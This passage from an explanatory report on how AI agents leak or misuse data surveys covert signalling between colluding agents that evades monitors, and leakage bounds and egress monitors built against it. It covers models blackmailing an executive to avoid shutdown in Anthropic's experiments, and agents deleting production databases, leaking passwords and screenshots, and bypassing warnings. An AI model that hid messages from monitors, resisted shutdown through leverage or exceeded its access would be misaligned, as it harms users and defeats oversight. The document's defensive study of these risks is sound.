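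Prompt injection makes this easier for the attacker, who can plant text specifying which fact to look for and how to signal it. The attacker then only has to watch for the signal. Because the planted text defines the signal, the agent and attacker need no shared background. Hiding untrusted text from the agent, as FIDES does, makes such instructions much harder to deliver.

*Don't Judge an Agent by Its Messages* (Pandey, Duttagupta and colleagues, 2026) studied a single compromised sender. A small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, read incident reports and wrote short messages, which a fixed program used to send each report to one of 16 destinations. Each report also contained a private yes-or-no fact that the task didn't require. The compromised system generated several ordinary messages and chose which one to send partly based on the private fact.

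When the system could choose from up to 16 messages, an outsider who knew the method recovered the private fact in all 8,192 test rounds. The system still routed 98.6% of reports correctly, compared with 98.9% for an honest system. Monitors that looked for unusual wording did no better than chance. A monitor that knew the selection method could usually detect it over 16 messages, but a refined version of the attack brought that monitor close to chance and still revealed the fact 97.7% of the time.

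Pandey and colleagues also prove that an honest sender and a leaking one can produce exactly the same overall pattern of messages, so an auditor can't always tell them apart without knowing which private record lay behind each message. Their attack requires control of the software that runs the model, which an attacker would not normally gain just by planting text.

### What present agents have done

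*Despite Instructions* (Dineen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested whether two agents can develop a code while they work. One agent knew which of four network connections was malicious and had instructions to keep this confidential. It wrote updates about a public report, and a second agent, working for a customer, decided which connection to block. Both scored a point if the second agent blocked the malicious one. A monitor screened each update for hints and codes. The agents started with no code, and their only feedback was which connection the second agent blocked and whether that was correct.

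After 60 rounds, pairs of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol chose the right connection 98.8% of the time, compared with 25% by chance, and the monitor approved all of their final updates. Each update therefore carried close to two bits. Without its memory of earlier rounds, the second agent's accuracy fell to about chance, so it had learned to interpret its partner's wording. The monitor judged each update separately, with no memory of earlier rounds.

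Other models varied widely as senders. GPT-5.6 Terra did nearly as well as Sol, Claude Opus 5 succeeded in three games out of ten, and GPT-5.6 Luna stayed near chance. The monitor rejected nearly all of Claude Sonnet 5's final messages.

There is also some evidence that models share expectations before they interact. When Dineen and colleagues asked separate copies of Sol to match four values with four sentences about the weather, the copies favoured the same order, from clear skies to thunderstorms. Schroeder de Witt cites studies in which models made the same obvious choices without consulting each other, including *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026), which compared more than 20 models.

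An agent may also find partners that nobody assigned to it. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, investigated the Hugging Face incident and reported that OpenAI agents coordinated the attack over several days on an unsanctioned message board. OpenAI had not enabled communication between agents in many of the training environments where this behaviour began.

So some current agents can agree on a hidden signal, and will use one against instructions when they gain from it. It is much less clear whether they would pick out the most damaging fact in a file. In the experiment with the four connections, the researchers chose the secret and rewarded the agents for communicating it. The agents on the message board could send far more than a few bits, so they didn't need to choose which fact mattered most. The third premise is plausible for capable agents, but these studies didn't test it.

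### Attempts to certify a bound

An owner can limit leaks more firmly by restricting the form of messages than by searching them for secrets. In the routing task, Pandey and colleagues replaced each message with a standard label for its destination, or a label for rejection. With 17 possible labels, a message could carry at most about 4.1 bits. It could reveal even less about the private fact, because a sender that routes a report correctly has to use the correct label. If the fact is equally likely to be true or false, the leak in bits is at most twice the error rate. The compromised sender made errors in 1.4% of cases, so the leak was at most 0.028 bits, even if the sender and receiver shared a secret key.

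The bound is weaker for a rare fact like the diagnosis. If 1% of reports concern patients with the disease and a hostile sender misroutes exactly those, its error rate would look normal, since the honest sender misrouted 1.1%. But a receiver that knew the correct destinations could identify every patient with the disease. Pandey and colleagues' general formula reflects this, allowing a leak of up to about 0.12 bits at an error rate of 1%. Fixed labels also don't work for a receiver that needs free text.

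*Verifier-Bound Communication for LLM Agents* (Tailor, 2026) applies the idea to longer exchanges between agents. A message enters the shared record only if a small checking program approves it. The program accepts only one standard form, so agents can't signal through the order of fields or the choice between two names for the same tool. If several answers are equally acceptable, a public random number helps determine which one the agent must give. A cryptographic proof shows that the message followed these rules.

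For a conversation of $T$ messages, the guarantee has the form

$$\text{total leakage} \;\le\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} (\ell_t + r_t)$$

where $\ell_t$ is what the approved content of message $t$ can reveal, and $r_t$ is an allowance for channels that the checker doesn't fully close, such as timing. The guarantee assumes that no message bypasses the checker and that every allowance is large enough. If the owner overlooks a channel, the certified total will be too low.

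Tailor also proves a lower bound on how much can leak. If $M$ acceptable answers remain and colluding agents can choose freely among them, a message can carry at least $\log_2 M$ bits. For example, four equally good plans leave room for two bits, however tightly the checker controls the format.

In the strictest tests, a program trained to recover the secret did no better than guessing, and the highest estimate of leakage was 0.0636 bits. Against an attacker that adapted its strategy, the highest estimate was 2.585 bits, which is about a fiftieth of a 128-bit key but far more than is needed to reveal the diagnosis. Both figures come from particular attacks, so a better attack might recover more.

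In tests with small open models, the recovery program beat guessing by about 35 percentage points on planning and negotiation, but by only 2 points on summarising. Tailor attributes the weakness in planning to the larger number of acceptable choices.

Proving every message took a median of 27.5 seconds per turn. Proving about one message in six made the other turns almost instant but gave less assurance. In a comparison of simpler defences, a fixed format without proofs also left the recovery program doing no better than guessing. The proofs may therefore be more useful for showing that agents followed the rules than for reducing leakage further.

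*An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (Metere, 2026) describes a monitor that cleans data as it leaves the system. Metere works for Enclawed, which makes the monitor. It standardises text, can reword or delay messages, and limits how much suspicious content can be sent to each destination. It also filters images and audio unless they carry a digital signature from an approved source. The design assumes that the agent may be compromised but that the host computer, the monitor and the signing keys are not.

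Metere tested it against 15 ways of hiding data. With every protection switched on, 14 leaked nothing. The other hides data in a property of images that the monitor can't remove without ruining the image, so the monitor limits it to 3 bits per image by default. At that rate, 43 images could carry a 128-bit key unless the budget ran out first.

The default mode is much weaker. It reduced leakage through text by 60.2% on average, because several protections record the changes they would have made instead of making them, to avoid damaging legitimate messages.

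A measured leakage of zero applies only to the methods tested. The benchmark also did not test having a language model reword each message, and Dineen and colleagues' results suggest that rewording wouldn't reliably stop agents that can adapt to it. When a separate model paraphrased every update from the first round, all three pairs they tested still learned to communicate, with final accuracy between 75% and 87.5%.

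Metere also acknowledges that an agent can always leak one bit by choosing whether to send a message. One bit is less than a hundredth of a 128-bit key, but it is enough to reveal the diagnosis.

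## Harm done entirely through permitted actions

Even if an owner closed every hidden channel, labelled all the data correctly, and wrote a policy that matched the user's request, the agent could still do harm, because some harmful acts use the same tools, data and recipients as the task itself. Companies already have this problem with their staff. In *AI Insider Threat*, McDaniel (2026) points out that the official US definitions of an insider threat depend on a person's access, not intent, and that agents now have that access.

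These harms differ in what a rule would have to take into account to forbid them and still allow the task:

| Harm | Example | What the rule would depend on |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure in the wrong setting | The agent mentions an employee's operation in his performance review | Why he told people, and what the new message is for |
| Inference | The agent works out an illness from calendars and lunch orders | Which harmless records are revealing together |
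| Biased or self-serving decision | The agent ranks an employee last because he is job-hunting | How the agent would have ranked him otherwise |
| Pressure or misleading advice | The agent rushes its user into a payment | Whether the advice is true and fair |
| Destruction within scope | The agent deletes the wrong database during a cleanup | Which database the user meant |

### A permitted reader in the wrong setting

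Dev emails Ana and Mira that he is having an operation in March, so that they can arrange cover. In April, Mira asks Ana for comments for Dev's performance review. Ana's agent has read the email and mentions that Dev was away for surgery. A check on readers like the one in FIDES would let the message through because Mira was already permitted to read the email, but Dev would still have good reason to object to the agent mentioning his surgery in this context.

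The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity explains why. People share information under the norms of a particular setting, and passing it on in a way that breaks those norms violates their privacy. The theory describes a flow of information by its subject, sender, recipient, type, and transmission principle, which is the condition under which people share it. Dev told Mira about his surgery so that she could plan for his absence, whereas the agent told her as part of a judgement on his work. The subject, recipient, and type of information are the same, but the transmission principle differs.

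*The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) gives a simpler example, in which sharing a postal address is appropriate for arranging a delivery but not for a product-support request. It also counts disclosing more than the task requires as a violation.

A rule could block such disclosures without blocking the task if the monitor could identify the purpose of each message. According to *Privacy Conductor* (2026), access rules based on people's roles can't express a transmission principle, but rules based on wider attributes can. For example, a company could let a manager receive health information for planning leave but not for appraisals. To apply that rule, someone has to label one sentence of Dev's email as health information, and something has to identify Mira's request as part of an appraisal. If a language model does either job, the rule is only as reliable as the model's classifications.

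In *Capable but Careless*, Goel and Gurevych (2026) tested how well agents make this judgement without such a rule. They gave 15 agents 117 everyday requests in a simulated workspace that included a messenger, a calendar and a shop. Each scenario contained items that the agent had to share and others that it had to leave out. In one, a user asks the agent to send a colleague the office supplies list, and the open shopping list also contains personal items. With no attacker involved, the agents leaked something in 67.9% of scenarios on average, and 12 of the 15 leaked in more than half.

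Those rates are probably much higher than in ordinary use, because the researchers searched for scenarios in which other models completed the task and leaked. They treat the results as a ranking of agents. Claude Opus 4.7 shared everything required in 81.2% of scenarios and leaked in 13.7%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's figures were 96.6% and 98.3%. An agent can therefore be fairly useful and still be discreet. Three simple interventions reduced the leak rate by 33 to 36 percentage points among runs where the agent attempted the task, and increased task completion.

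In *CI-Work*, Fu, Qin and colleagues (2026) found more of a trade-off in simulated office work. They tested nine models, including GPT-5 and Grok-3, which newer models have since replaced. Each task typically involved four pieces of essential information and four sensitive ones. The models disclosed at least one sensitive piece in 15.8% to 50.9% of cases. DeepSeek-R1, which leaked the least, passed on only 53% of the essential information. Results with more essential information conveyed also tended to show more leakage, though the correlation was modest, at 0.40.

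Messages to superiors leaked more than messages to subordinates, and messages within the company generally leaked more than messages to outsiders. The models seem better at withholding information from outsiders than at judging what a manager should be told. Reader labels have the same weakness, since a manager is often permitted to read the information.

### Facts that no record contains

An agent can also work out something that nobody has written down. Suppose 1% of a company's staff have a certain disease. The agent can read calendars, lunch orders and travel expenses, which are open to everyone in the company. It finds three habits in one employee, each ten times as common among people with the disease as among other people. If the habits are otherwise unrelated, each multiplies the odds by ten:

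$$\frac{1}{99} \times 10 \times 10 \times 10 \approx 10.1$$

The probability that the employee has the disease rises from 1% to about 9% after one clue, 50% after two and 91% after three. Labels don't stop the agent from telling anyone in the company, because its conclusion carries the combined restrictions of its sources, and these sources have none.

The clues may also be spread across several agents. *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (2025) studies agents that each hold data that is harmless by itself. An outsider who questions them in turn may be able to infer a sensitive fact that none of them holds.

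Language models are good at this kind of inference. *GraphProfiler* (Khan, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that infers attributes such as age, income and occupation from a person's ordinary posts, succeeding 86.7% of the time on one benchmark and 84.6% on another. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (2026) found that agents can also identify people by combining weak clues with other available information. Little research addresses the problem. *Position* (2025), which argues that privacy involves more than what models memorise, found that only 5.8% of published work dealt with inferring attributes indirectly.

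A rule could forbid the agent from combining certain records, much as the Rule of Two forbids certain combinations of access. But 20 kinds of record can form 1,140 sets of three, and nobody could review them all for every fact they might reveal. Such a rule could also block useful tasks, many of which require combining records. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* reports that safeguards against linking records reduced the risk but could make agents worse at legitimate tasks.

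An owner can measure how much an agent's stored records reveal. *Disclosure Begets Disclosure* (2026) does this by giving a simulated user's full record to a language model and counting how many of 24 personal attributes the model infers correctly. The same test on a real user would need a list of the facts that matter and the correct answers, which are themselves sensitive.

### Decisions and leverage

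An agent can use what it has read without telling anyone. Suppose Mira asks Ana's agent to help her choose who should get a training place. The agent has read that Dev is looking for another job, so it ranks him last. The ranking contains only names that Mira already knows.

The email has biased the decision if the agent would have ranked Dev higher without it. A single ranking can't show this, so Ana could run the ranking several times with the email and several times without it, and compare the results. She could also keep her mailbox out of the task, which would prevent this bias and still let the agent do the ranking. But an agent that decides which patients a hospital sees first needs their diagnoses, and no access rule can make it weigh them fairly.

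An agent may also use what it reads to protect itself. Lynch, Wright and colleagues (2025) tested this at Anthropic in *Agentic Misalignment* by having 16 models from several developers handle email at an invented company. In the main scenario, the agent's goal was to promote American industry. It read in the company's emails that an executive named Kyle Johnson planned to shut it down at five o'clock that afternoon, and that he was having an affair.

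Many models wrote to Johnson and threatened to expose the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. An explicit instruction not to use personal affairs as leverage made blackmail less common but didn't eliminate it.

The agent needed permission to read and send email to do its job. A check on who may read each piece of information would probably have let the threat to Johnson through too, since he already knew about his own affair. In another scenario, models leaked confidential designs to a competitor whose aims were closer to their own. Labels listing who may read the designs could have stopped the leak, because the competitor was not a permitted reader.

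A rule against writing to Johnson would have prevented the blackmail, but it would also have blocked ordinary messages to him. A second model could check outgoing mail for threats and would probably catch an explicit one. A message that expressed concern for Johnson's privacy and asked him to reconsider the shutdown would be harder to classify.

The main objection to these experiments is that the scenarios were contrived, and the researchers acknowledged much of this. They had left the models few options besides failing or doing harm. They had also put the shutdown and the affair close together in a small set of emails, which may have suggested using the affair to prevent the shutdown. They knew of no such behaviour in real use.

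When the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the scenario was real, it resorted to blackmail in 55.1% of the runs where it said the scenario was real and in 6.5% of those where it said it was a test. This makes it harder to dismiss the blackmail as the model playing along with a test. It doesn't prove that believing the scenario was real caused the blackmail, because the runs may have differed in other ways. The rates are a poor guide to what would happen in an actual company, but the experiments show that a model can find leverage in ordinary email and use it without an attacker or an instruction to do so.

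Newer models do much better on this test. Anthropic reported in *Teaching Claude why* (2026) that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 had resorted to blackmail in it. But the scenario is now famous, so a model may recognise it, which makes good behaviour there weaker evidence of how the model would behave in unpublished scenarios. Human Resources Director's *An AI agent gave out confidential information to save itself* (2026) describes a recent experiment by the mathematician Hannah Fry with an autonomous agent called Cass. One demonstration can't show how common such behaviour is, but it suggests that the problem isn't limited to Anthropic's scenario.

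### What the agent tells its user

Almost any assistant needs permission to answer its user, and the answer can do harm by itself. Suppose Ana's agent can't make payments above 50 euros. It can still recommend that she make a larger one. If it has seen in her calendar that she boards a plane in ten minutes, it can tell her that the offer is about to expire. Its effective authority includes whatever it can persuade Ana to do, even though its permissions haven't changed. AISI's agents tried something similar when they invented people to persuade a software maintainer.

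A rule can prevent some bad advice. For example, a hospital could have its software insert every dose from an approved table, so that the model never writes one. This works because the hospital can list the right doses in advance. No such table exists for whether to accept a job or sign a contract, and a rule against all advice on those subjects would prevent the model from doing its task.

An agent can also give misleading advice unintentionally, because it can misunderstand the situation and still give a plausible explanation. In one case, such an explanation contributed to the destruction of a database.

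### Deletion with valid credentials

In *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, the engineer Alexey Grigorev, writing as alexeyondata, describes how this happened to him in February 2026. He was using Claude Code with Terraform, a tool that creates and destroys cloud servers, networks and databases, and keeps a state file that records what it manages. He wanted to add a new website to a setup that already ran an online course platform. The agent advised him to keep the two separate, but he wanted to save a few dollars a month.

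Grigorev had recently changed computers and left the state file on the old one, so Terraform treated the existing infrastructure as missing and started to build it again. He stopped it and told the agent to delete only the duplicates. Meanwhile, he copied over an archive that contained the old state file. The agent unpacked the archive, which replaced the current state file with one that listed the real course platform.

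The agent then proposed using `terraform destroy`, because this would be "cleaner and simpler" than deleting the resources with Amazon's command-line tool. That seemed logical to Grigorev, so he let it run. The command deleted the platform's database, which held two and a half years of students' work, along with its automated backups. Amazon found a copy that he couldn't see and restored the data about 24 hours after the deletion. Grigorev blames himself for relying too heavily on the agent.

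A ban on deletion would have saved the database, but it would also have prevented the cleanup Grigorev had asked for. A rule that let the agent delete only what it had created that evening could have protected the database and still allowed the cleanup. A monitor could enforce this rule if it kept its own list of new resources and didn't rely on a state file that the agent could replace. But Grigorev would have had to think of the rule beforehand.

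In another deletion, the agent had more access than its task needed. Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted a database belonging to PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. AI Incident Database's *Railway API* dates the deletion to April 24, 2026, and TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports that it took nine seconds.

According to Abdelwahab in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, published by the hosting company Railway, the agent was trying to fix something unrelated and decided that a deletion would help. It found an access token on the user's computer and used it to delete a storage volume. The token gave access to the user's entire account, although Railway also offers narrower ones. A token limited to a test environment would have prevented the deletion. But an agent that maintains the production database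 would need access to it and might still delete the wrong thing.

### Passwords and screenshots

Reading a file can itself disclose its contents, because an agent often sends what it reads to the company that runs the model. Roleke, a developer, tested this by putting realistic fake secrets in six projects and recording what coding agents such as Codex and Claude Code sent out. When he asked the agents to explore the code and help with setup, every agent sent at least one secret from each project on every run.

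Udinmwen (2026), in *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords*, reports a case from November 2026. During a routine code review, a coding assistant couldn't find its configuration file, so it read all of the computer's environment variables, which are settings that programs can look up, and leaked the live passwords among them. The assistant had repeatedly read entire configuration files over ten sessions, and it admitted leaking production passwords and access tokens for an HR system.

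An agent may use credentials it finds. *Antigravity agent exposed local secrets and performed unrequested external API calls*, a user's post on a Google forum, describes an agent that read a file of secrets and printed the tokens for some Telegram bots. The agent then used the tokens to contact Telegram and tried to send messages to several chats.

A rule could prevent most of these leaks without stopping the work, because a code reviewer may need to know that a program has a setting called `DATABASE_PASSWORD` but rarely needs the password. Such a rule is difficult to apply because permissions usually cover whole files, and a configuration file mixes passwords with harmless settings.

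Agents have also published confidential material because they had no better way to complete a request. Markovic (2026), in *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos*, reports on an investigation by the security company Glow. Developers had asked agents to show reviewers that a change to a program's interface worked. GitHub's command-line tool couldn't attach images, so some agents created public repositories, put screenshots there and linked to them. One set showed a utility company's billing records.

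Glow counted more than 13,000 images from developers at over 300 organisations. Heaton (2026), in *Nobody attacked. The AI agent published the screenshots itself*, notes that Glow sells software for controlling agents and hasn't explained how it found or counted the images. However, a separate check by *The Hacker News* found about 130 public repositories created by one of the tools involved. The agents had permission to create repositories, and Heaton points out that they broke no rule they had been given.

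An information-flow label on the screenshots could have stopped their release, but these companies had no such check. GitHub has since added a way to attach images from the command line. This may prevent more of these leaks than another prohibition would, because the agent no longer needs a workaround to complete its task.

### Keeping data away from the model

The most direct way to keep an agent from misusing data is to withhold what its task doesn't need, a practice called data minimisation. *Loyal Agents* (2026) describes AirGapAgent, a 2024 system that gives an agent only the data relevant to its task. For passwords, NVIDIA recommends a dedicated secrets manager to keep them out of the agent's reach. The software can then insert a password after the model has written the tool call, as FIDES does with its variables.

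An agent can also turn out to need the data that was withheld. If a login fails because the stored password ends in a stray space, an agent that can't see the password may never find the fault. In Dev's performance review, leaving out his surgery protects his privacy but may make a missed deadline look like carelessness. Somebody has to decide which data is relevant before the work begins, when that may not yet be clear.

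Redaction also does little to prevent inference. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) notes that removing personal details can't fully address the harm from combining records. If the company deleted every diagnosis from its files, the calendars, lunch orders and expenses would still reveal the employee's illness. Khan and his team's system cites the posts behind more than 98% of its predictions, which could help an owner choose what else to remove, but only for the attributes that somebody has told it to look for.

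When the task needs the data, the owner can have one session read it and another act. In Anthropic's scenario, one session could have read the company's mail and filled in a fixed form, and a second session, given only that form, could have written any message to Johnson. The second session would not have known about the affair, so it would have had nothing to threaten him with.

But the second session would also lack useful details, such as that Johnson was on leave and the message should go to someone else. A free-text box on the form would let the agent include those details, but it could also include the affair. Even a fixed form can leak a little information, and the owner has to design a new one for each kind of task. Separating the sessions also doesn't prevent misleading advice if the session that reads the mail also answers the user.

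### Undo, delay and approval

Reversible operations limit the damage without anyone having to predict which action will be wrong. After the PocketOS incident, Railway changed its programming interface so that users can undo a deletion for 48 hours. Railway's website already allowed this, but the agent had used an older route that deleted immediately.

An undo period helps only if somebody notices the damage before it ends. If an agent deletes a database at six on Friday evening, a 48-hour undo period ends at six on Sunday evening. A company that discovers the loss at nine on Monday morning is 15 hours too late. A longer period would help, but storing the data would cost more, and people who want their information erased would have to wait longer.

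The agent also mustn't be able to destroy the means of recovery. Grigorev's automated backups disappeared with his database, so he now keeps copies that Terraform doesn't manage. Every night, his system restores a copy and runs a query to check that the backup works. He also added deletion protection, but notes that someone can still turn it off from the command line.

Disclosures are much harder to reverse. Heaton advises companies to delete the published screenshots but assume that somebody has already copied them. A company can make a leaked password useless by changing it, but it has no similar remedy for a patient's leaked diagnosis.

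If an action can't be undone, the software can delay it. Holding each of the agent's emails for ten minutes would let Ana cancel one, but only if she looks at it during that time. The delays would also add an hour to a task that requires six emails, each written after the reply to the last.

Requiring approval ensures that someone can review an action before it happens. Grigorev no longer lets agents run Terraform commands. He reads every plan and runs the commands himself, which gives up much of the convenience of having an agent. Heaton recommends requiring approval for a narrower set of actions, those that make something public. Asking only about irreversible actions reduces the number of prompts. People who see too many prompts tend to approve them automatically.

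The prompt also has to contain the right information. Grigorev knew the agent was about to run `terraform destroy`, but the agent's explanation made it sound safe. A list of the databases and servers that the command would delete might have alerted him, provided it came from Terraform or the cloud provider rather than the agent.

The agent must also be unable to approve its own request, so a warning that any program can dismiss can't stand in for a person's approval. Prisma, which makes database software, describes a case in which an agent was asked to change one field and ended up deleting 87 tables. The software's warnings named the options for bypassing them, and the agent used one.

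Remembering earlier approvals saves time but can create new risks. InfoQ's *Claude Code Has Been Leaking Secrets through its "Don't Ask Again" Feature* (2026) reports that Claude Code saved approved commands in a local settings file. Some of these commands contained passwords, and developers then published the file on GitHub with their code. Single-use approvals don't need to be saved, but the user has to approve every irreversible action separately.

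Approval gives little protection against misleading advice, because the agent may have misled the person who approves. For large payments, a company could require approval from a second person who hasn't spoken to the agent, as some already do to prevent employee fraud. That takes up another person's time, and someone using an agent at home may have nobody to ask.
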